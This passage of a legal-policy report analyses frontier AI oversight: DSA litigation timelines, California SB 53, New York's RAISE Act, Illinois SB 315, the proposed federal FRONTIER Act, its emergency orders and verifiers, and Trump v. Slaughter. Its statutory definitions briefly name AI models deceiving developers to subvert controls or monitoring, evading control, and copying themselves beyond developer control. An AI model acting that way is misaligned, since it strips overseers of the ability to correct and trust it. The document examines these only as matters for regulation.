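The DSA is the best guide to how such cases might go, since the Commission enforces it too, often against the same kind of company. Four early challenges took between about 19 and 28 months:

| Company | What it challenged | Sued | Judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | Status as a very large platform | June 2023 | September 2025 | Commission won |
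| Amazon | Status as a very large platform | July 2023 | November 2025 | Commission won |
| Meta | Supervisory fee | Early 2024 | September 2025 | Commission lost |
| TikTok | Supervisory fee | Early 2024 | September 2025 | Commission lost |

Amazon briefly won a suspension of its duty to publish an archive of advertisements. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension, because a delay that could last several years would undermine the law's aims.

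The DSA makes the largest platforms pay a fee for their own supervision, based partly on how many users they have. In the fee rulings, the General Court held that the Commission should have set the method for counting users in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and member states can block. The Commission had instead set it in its decisions on individual companies. The court annulled those decisions but kept their effects in place for up to a year after the judgments became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

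The AI Office could make the same kind of mistake by exceeding its legal powers. The Commission needs a delegated act to change the 10^25 threshold, and it cannot use guidelines or a voluntary code to create a duty that the AI Act does not contain. A developer might win a court challenge on this ground even if it could not fault the Office's science.

X's case will be the first court test of a DSA fine. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the Commission fined the company €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, its inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. X sued in February 2026. At the pace of the earlier cases, it would get a judgment between late 2027 and mid-2028. If a dispute over a frontier model took as long, its outcome would depend largely on whether the court suspended the Commission's decision in the meantime.

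Litigation under the AI Act itself has barely begun. In 2024 a Bulgarian court hearing a dispute over a mobile phone contract asked the Court of Justice about the Act's right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that case does not involve the Office. Developers have had little reason to sue the Office, because answering its questions costs them far less than a recall or a fine would.

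## State oversight of frontier AI in New York, California and Illinois

The EU's AI Office can recall a model, but no American state has expressly given a public body that power. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar statutes amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

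California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315 will not require large developers to have a safety framework or an audit until 2028.

### Who does what

New York has come closest to creating a regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* assigns oversight to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It receives incident reports, along with regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. It may also make regulations to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

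A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and DIGIT does not have to find the model safe, so the requirement only resembles a licence. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A full year's penalty would be $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, although the attorney general could probably seek a larger penalty as well.

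The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) divides oversight among three state bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, the Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether the definitions need updating, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to let developers meet an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead of California's. Changing the computing threshold or adding a duty therefore requires new legislation.

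In Illinois, developers report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Large developers must also hire independent auditors.

| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones |
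| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same definition | Also central to the law, which follows the other two closely |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to make rules | DIGIT may make rules to implement the Act | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards | Private auditors check compliance but cannot add duties |
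| Power to stop a model | No express power, apart from the ban on operating without a filed statement | No express power | No express power |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| Funding | Charges shared among large developers | State budget; the law imposes no charge on developers | Developers hire their own auditors |

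New York and California share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's funding clause gives DIGIT some protection from budget cuts, but it refers only to "pro rata shares" without specifying whether they depend on revenue, computing power or the number of companies. DIGIT could avoid a dispute like the one over the EU's supervisory fees by setting the calculation method in a regulation before it sends the first bills.

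### What New York took out

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also describes a requirement to hire an independent auditor every year.

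New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's law in most respects, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

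Her objection was partly justified. The EPA's record shows how much a company can dispute in the phrase "unreasonable risk", and New York's bill would have applied it to harms that nobody had yet seen. But that clause was the only one that prohibited releasing a model because it was too dangerous. Under the amended Act, a developer that follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures can release a model even if DIGIT thinks it is unsafe.

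Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Hochul was considering whether to add "kill switches", emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an out-of-control model. This would need careful drafting, because a duty to build a switch does not by itself allow the state to order its use.

Other laws might fill part of the gap. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and California's unfair competition law allows similar orders. Courts might grant such orders against a developer that persistently ignored its framework, though none has yet decided the question.

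On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading companies from developing or deploying new models, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports. They are suing under a general business statute rather than SB 53. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. If they win, the court will have imposed a halt that no state AI law expressly allows.

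### The terms developers define

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects. The developer decides:

- which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how to measure them;
- which safeguards to apply when a model reaches one of its thresholds;
- whether those safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
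- how it uses outside evaluators;
- when a changed model is different enough to need a new report.

A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The difference is slight, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks identical, but DIGIT could use New York's wording to justify a regulation demanding more specific commitments.

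Letting developers write their own safety commitments reduces the states' legal risk. An agency that set its own limit on dangerous capabilities would have to defend the evidence behind it, as the EPA did with methylene chloride. Under SB 53, the attorney general only has to prove that a company broke a commitment it wrote itself, and the company would have trouble arguing that its own commitment was unreasonable or unsupported by science.

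This approach leaves the states with less authority. A developer can relax its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and neither law requires the state to approve it. The approach also gives companies a reason to make few promises, or vague ones. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the AI Office can judge whether a developer's criteria are good enough. In California, a developer can replace the three-month timetable for risk summaries with another reasonable one, whereas in New York DIGIT has to agree to such a change.

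Ambiguity can also reappear in the companies' own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required the safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A court deciding such a case would have to interpret a company's policy document with little guidance from the statute.

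There are still good reasons to start with transparency requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Published frameworks also let a legislature compare companies' promises before deciding what to require. But this works only if somebody checks the promises and lawmakers are willing to act when those promises are too weak.

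The statutes define reportable incidents more tightly, but three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" become reportable only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test the developer designed to provoke that behaviour.

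The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries, so SB 53 would have required a report only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company in a way that showed a higher risk. The law's exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. The state would still have to prove both the deception and the higher risk. To learn from near misses, a regulator needs a broader definition of a reportable incident.

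### Outside checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois's law as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The law also sets rules on auditors' access to information and on publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

But the audits examine compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. An auditor can report that a company ignored its own threshold for biological risk, but a company could pass with a threshold that is far too high. Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them, as accountants do. Even so, an audit would give a prosecutor much better evidence than a company's own account.

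New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The project has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre could find weaknesses that a compliance audit would miss, but DIGIT would still need a legal basis to make a company fix them.

Two bills from California's 2025–26 session concern who checks AI systems. The first version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Such bodies are now often called independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed to assess whether a developer manages its models' risks adequately. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence if someone sued over injury or damage caused by the model. AB 1405 proposed a state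 register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct.

In those forms, neither bill required frontier developers to undergo audits. SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 could have exposed bad auditors, but it would not have created demand for good ones. Tam's November 2026 survey found compulsory audits only in Illinois.

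### The record so far

California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but the public knows little about how it is working. Developers have published frameworks, including one that Anthropic released in December 2025. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so it may show how many incidents there were but not which companies were involved. No penalty under the law was publicly known by early December 2026.

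New York is still preparing to implement the RAISE Act. On 21 September Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time employee, although other staff in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The registration portal opened in November, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson would not say what happens to a company that fails to register. The department's guidance requires developers to file summaries of internal risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the first should arrive by the end of April 2027.

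The Illinois law has no enforcement record yet, and its first audits are more than a year away.

### Who has sued

President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws in December 2025. The next month the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws, partly on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify the most onerous ones by 11 March 2026. The order named only one law, Colorado's on discrimination by AI systems, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes.

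xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate by race and sex, contrary to the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument has no obvious application to a law about catastrophic risk, so even a clear federal victory in Colorado would do little damage to SB 53.

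As of early December 2026, no lawsuit by the task force or a developer over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 was publicly known. The laws might still not survive a challenge, because developers have had other reasons not to sue. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying costs them little. Suing would also embarrass a company that says it supports regulation. The railroads fought the Interstate Commerce Commission over orders that cut their rates, and no state has yet given a frontier developer a comparable reason to sue.

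### Preemption

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, and courts can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or regulates a field that Congress has reserved for itself. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI statute that preempts state law, though the proposed FRONTIER Act contains a preemption clause.

The president cannot fill that gap alone. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating a task force changes nobody's legal duties, because the government must still identify a state law, sue and persuade a judge to block it. The executive order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The commission would need authority from Congress to adopt one, and judges would now decide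 for themselves whether existing statutes grant that authority.

Under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that this power limits state laws even when Congress has not acted. The *Wabash* ruling, which helped to bring about the Interstate Commerce Commission, was an early example. Modern courts are much more tolerant of state laws. They usually strike down a law that favours local companies over outsiders, but none of the three AI laws does that, so a challenger would generally have to show that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local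 benefits.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in very cramped conditions, although almost all the pork sold there came from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

The current state duties do not contradict each other. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day one, and the cost of an extra report is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A developer could still argue that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, while a company trains a frontier model once for everybody. A New York order to stop training a model in California would be much easier to attack on this ground, since the developer could not obey it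 only in New York.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is probably a developer's best ground for a challenge. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply a lenient test when a state requires a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, but they apply a much stricter one when a state makes a company express opinions on a disputed subject.

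In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked two of the state's reporting requirements. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and similar content. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a duty to assess and report how websites might expose children to harm. The judges thought that duty forced companies to give opinions and pushed them to censor lawful material.

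A developer could argue that having to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk also forces it to give an opinion on a controversial question. The law might be struck down even though developers can choose their own wording, because X could choose its own definitions too. California's best reply is that it is asking about a product's physical dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, and is not pressing anyone to remove lawful speech.

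xAI has already made a compelled-speech claim against a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. This is mildly encouraging for the state, but a description of training data is much more plainly factual than a judgement about catastrophe.

Even a successful challenge might leave part of SB 53 in force. The statute requires courts to keep any provisions that can work without the invalid ones. The requirement to file confidential incident reports could survive a ruling against the public risk assessments, because many regulated companies already give the government similar information.

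### State courts and Loper Bright

*Loper Bright* does not govern how courts treat DIGIT's interpretation of the RAISE Act, because the ruling rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers only federal agencies. Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* made the same point in July 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division. The governor later vetoed it.

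Each state has its own rules on when courts defer to agencies. New York judges often accept an agency's rational reading of a technical term but decide ordinary questions of statutory meaning for themselves. California judges give an agency's reading more or less weight depending on its expertise and how carefully it reached its view. Under SB 53 they will have few agency readings to weigh, because the state will mostly present its interpretation as the attorney general's argument in a lawsuit. But the statute requires judges to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, much as the Law Lords interpreted the British embryo law without such a requirement.

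DIGIT faces a different risk under New York law. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health council's smoking restrictions, even though the council had broad power to protect health. The judges thought the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature, which had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. In 2014, the same court used this reasoning to overturn New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

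A regulation explaining what a framework must contain would probably pass this test. One that banned unreasonably risky models would likely fail, because the legislature passed such a ban in 2025 and then repealed it.

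## Proposals for a US federal frontier AI regulator

No state law on frontier AI expressly lets a public body halt a model. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce that power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

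The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft gave oversight to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department office, with $300 million over three years. The draft's transparency and auditing duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The Act has no expiry date, but its only funding is fees to cover the cost of registering developers, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the regulator's work separately.

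### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do most of the work, which includes writing rules, receiving incident reports and licensing private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote. Only the Secretary could issue an emergency order, after consulting the Under Secretary but without needing their agreement.

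A company's duties would depend on its size:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it keeps to the framework.
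- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

The definition of an incident is wider than California's. It includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

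A developer leaves the lowest size group only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would stay there. The bill also counts the revenue and spending of a developer's "affiliates", but defines these as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a parent that owns the developer directly. A judge might correct such an obvious omission, but a small developer with a rich parent would have a respectable argument that the parent's revenue and spending should not count.

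### Three rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue rules that set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, govern the licensing of verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. That is very little time to draft three sets of rules and take public comments. Ofcom needed almost 17 months to bring its first online safety codes into force. A rushed agency is more likely to leave a serious objection unanswered, which would give anyone challenging the rules in court an easy argument.

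Large developers must publish frameworks a year after enactment, even if the rules are late. But the duty to retain a verifier begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on work, and the bill sets no deadline for granting that licence. An administration that disliked the system could therefore delay this duty by not licensing any verifiers.

The power to set "minimum requirements" for frameworks is also unclear. The bill mostly requires a framework to contain information about how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests models and decides whether to release them. If the Under Secretary added a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above a certain level of biological risk, a developer would argue that the power covers only what a framework must describe. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* would support this argument,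 because it calls the rulemaking authority "narrow".

The bill sends challenges to emergency orders, but not challenges to the rules, to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. A company based in Texas could therefore challenge a rule in a Texas federal court, and the Fifth Circuit would hear any appeal.

### Private verifiers

The verifiers would be independent verification organizations (IVOs). To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also have to find every element of the IVO's plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

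An IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether the planned response is enough. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, argues that nobody can write testing rules that will stay up to date. It would rather have the government set the goal and let competing verifiers improve the methods.

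As with California's SB 813, developers could pick a lenient verifier. The bill addresses this by revoking an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict, but it might make them too strict, since an IVO could protect its licence by listing every weakness it can imagine. The threat of losing its licence also matters more than usual, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct.

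More seriously, the bill doesn't clearly give anyone the power to make a developer follow an IVO's advice. It sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access or not responding to its report, but none for having inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary could demand further assessments, but those would only produce more reports.

One line does require the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A determined regulator might cite this as authority to order a developer to fix its safeguards. But the line appears in a list of rules about overseeing IVOs, so the developer would have the better argument. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

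### When benefits outweigh risk

IVOs would judge whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

The result depends heavily on the estimates. In an invented example, a model will bring benefits of $10 billion but could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is 1%, its expected cost is $10 billion, which equals the benefits. The last column shows the results for a model with ten times the benefits.

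| Estimated probability | Expected loss | Benefits of $10 billion | Benefits of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2 billion | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1% | $10 billion | Exact balance | Acceptable |
| 3% | $30 billion | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| 10% | $100 billion | Not acceptable | Exact balance |

An IVO that put the probability at 0.2% would approve the $10 billion model, while one that put it at 3% would not. Both estimates could be honest and careful, since there are no past catastrophes of this kind to base an estimate on.

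The last column shows that the test also allows more danger the more useful a model is, and the most capable models are likely to be both the most useful and the most dangerous. The definition would allow a 9% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster for a product worth $100 billion, which few people would accept.

The test also compares totals rather than the costs and benefits of each additional safeguard. Suppose the $10 billion model has a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe, and a $50 million safeguard would cut this to 0.1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $4 billion, but the model passes without it.

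The definition also doesn't specify what monetary value to assign to a death, whether the developer's profits count as benefits, or whether a benefit counts if a rival's safer model would provide it anyway.

There is a reasonable case for balancing risks against benefits, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk might ban every frontier model, and a regulator that ignored benefits would tend to be too cautious. The Under Secretary could reduce the disagreement by setting minimum requirements for assessments, including a common method for estimating probabilities. But a verifier or developer could challenge each part of that method, much as chemical companies have challenged the EPA's measures of "unreasonable risk".

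This part of the bill would probably produce fewer lawsuits than the chemicals law, because no penalty depends directly on the balance. The standard is also safer in court, largely because it would require little. Most lawsuits would come from IVOs that had lost a licence or failed to get one.

### How an emergency order works

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

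- The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has the burden of proof but can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision.
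- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons.
- A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.

The developer could normally go to court only after the Secretary issued a final order. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. The court would have to set a timetable within 10 days, but the bill has no deadline for the judgment.

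A developer could therefore lose a model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the order was lawful. That would be a serious loss in a fast-moving market, though many statutes allow a regulator to stop a dangerous product before the legal dispute is resolved. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether this covers a developer who accepts the law but claims that a particular order violates its right to free speech. The Supreme Court usually requires very clear wording before it reads a statute as barring constitutional claims from court, so the developer would probably get a hearing.

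Under the bill, an AI developer that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day from the start, whereas a railroad could ignore the Interstate Commerce Commission's early orders until a judge enforced them. People who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. The developer could not challenge a final order's validity in an enforcement case. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect the penalties, so the bill avoids the unsettled question of when an agency can impose fines itself.

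If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, he must apply them before issuing a final order. But the bill does not require him to publish any, so this clause could discourage a Secretary who wants more discretion from publishing them.

### What "imminent" means

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk, much as the state laws do, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition contains a probability or a time limit.

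The words "present or impending" describe the risk rather than the harm. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon arguably presents a risk today, even if nobody is planning an attack. On that reading, the Secretary could halt any model with a material catastrophic risk, and "imminent" would add almost nothing. A developer would reply that Congress must have included "imminent" for a reason, and that in ordinary English it means the harm is about to happen.

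Older cases partly support the government. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court held that under a waste law covering "imminent" danger to health or the environment, the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a small chance of a great harm can endanger public health as much as a large chance of a smaller one. The same court would hear appeals over emergency orders. But neither case involved a power to shut down a company's main product without a prior hearing, and judges might want more certainty before allowing that.

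Even on a generous reading, the word "material" is ambiguous. If the Secretary estimated a 0.2% chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, which sounds material, but there would be a 99.8% chance that the catastrophe would not happen. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether the statute covers this risk.

A numerical limit in the statute would not necessarily help. If Congress set it at 1%, the Secretary and the developer would argue over whether the true figure was 0.9% or 1.1%, even though nobody can measure it that precisely. A time limit, or a list of events such as a model copying itself beyond its developer's control, would be easier to apply.

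A developer might also argue that the Secretary must consider what the public would lose from a halt, even though the section on emergency orders doesn't mention benefits. The developer could cite *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before deciding that regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The Secretary could answer that Congress required balancing in the standard for IVOs and left it out here, presumably on purpose.

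### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. This is a strange choice, because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

Suppose the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027 would take 1.5 × 10^26 in 2028 and 0.75 × 10^26 in 2029. By then a developer could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold. The Secretary could not stop it, because emergency orders apply only to frontier models and to some models derived from one already under an order.

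The bill contradicts itself on this point. It tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to account for better algorithms, which will usually be a reason to lower the computing threshold. A court would almost certainly not let that instruction override the plain word "increase".

The one-way rule protects small companies by requiring Congress to approve any expansion of the regulator's remit. It may also reduce litigation, since companies rarely sue over lighter regulation and a safety group would struggle to show that a higher threshold had injured it. But a statute could protect small companies and still let the regulator cover a particular dangerous model, just as the European Commission can designate individual models below the EU's threshold.

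### What a court would review

Since *Loper Bright*, a judge decides what an unclear statute means unless Congress has left the question to the agency. The bill lets the agency define some terms, but not the most important ones.

| Question | Who decides first | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|---|
| What does "imminent" mean? | The Secretary | As a question of law that the judge decides |
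| Does this model present such a risk? | The Secretary | As a finding of fact, which stands if the Secretary explains it reasonably |
| What counts as a benefit? | The IVO, and the Under Secretary when licensing it | As law, though the power to set requirements for assessments may leave some choice |
| How probable is a catastrophe? | The IVO, and the Under Secretary when reviewing its licence | As a technical estimate that deserves considerable deference |
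| Is a change to a model "substantial"? | The developer, under the Under Secretary's criteria | As a question that Congress expressly left to the regulator, within limits |

A judge reviewing a final emergency order would ask whether it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law. Agencies can usually meet that standard more easily than the substantial-evidence test as the Fifth Circuit has applied it to the EPA's chemical rules. The major questions doctrine should also cause less trouble than usual, because the bill expressly grants the power to suspend a model.

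The bill still needs a careful edit. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but later cites six of them by letter, as subsections (k), (l), (o), (p), (t) and (v). A court would have no difficulty with this, because each letter's position in the alphabet matches the number of the definition. "Frontier model", for example, is the twelfth definition, and the bill cites it as (l).

The bill has other drafting slips. The clause on raising thresholds refers to companies subject to "sections 5 and 6", although the main duties are in sections 4 and 5. The list of violations that can lead to a penalty includes subsection (k) of section 5, which only lets state attorneys general ask for reports, so a developer can hardly violate it. The drafters probably meant subsection (l), on keeping records. A developer could argue that, as written, the bill sets no penalty for destroying records.

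The word "new" could cause a much bigger dispute. The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the provision targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But California could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acts are not new, and a court would give the statute's wording more weight than a sponsor's summary.

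### Trump v. Slaughter

Officials whom the president controls would make every decision under the bill. Until recently, Congress could have limited the president's power to dismiss such officials, as it did for members of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 removed most of Congress's power to set such limits.

President Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this clause in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC did not exercise executive power.

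The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises it for him must answer to him. He relied heavily on a debate in 1789, when the First Congress accepted that presidents could dismiss the heads of departments. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, and he considered each of these executive. A frontier AI regulator with any real authority over companies would do at least one of these things.

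Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887. Roberts answered that long practice cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement valid. For example, Congress had passed nearly 300 clauses letting it veto executive decisions before the Court struck down that practice in 1983.

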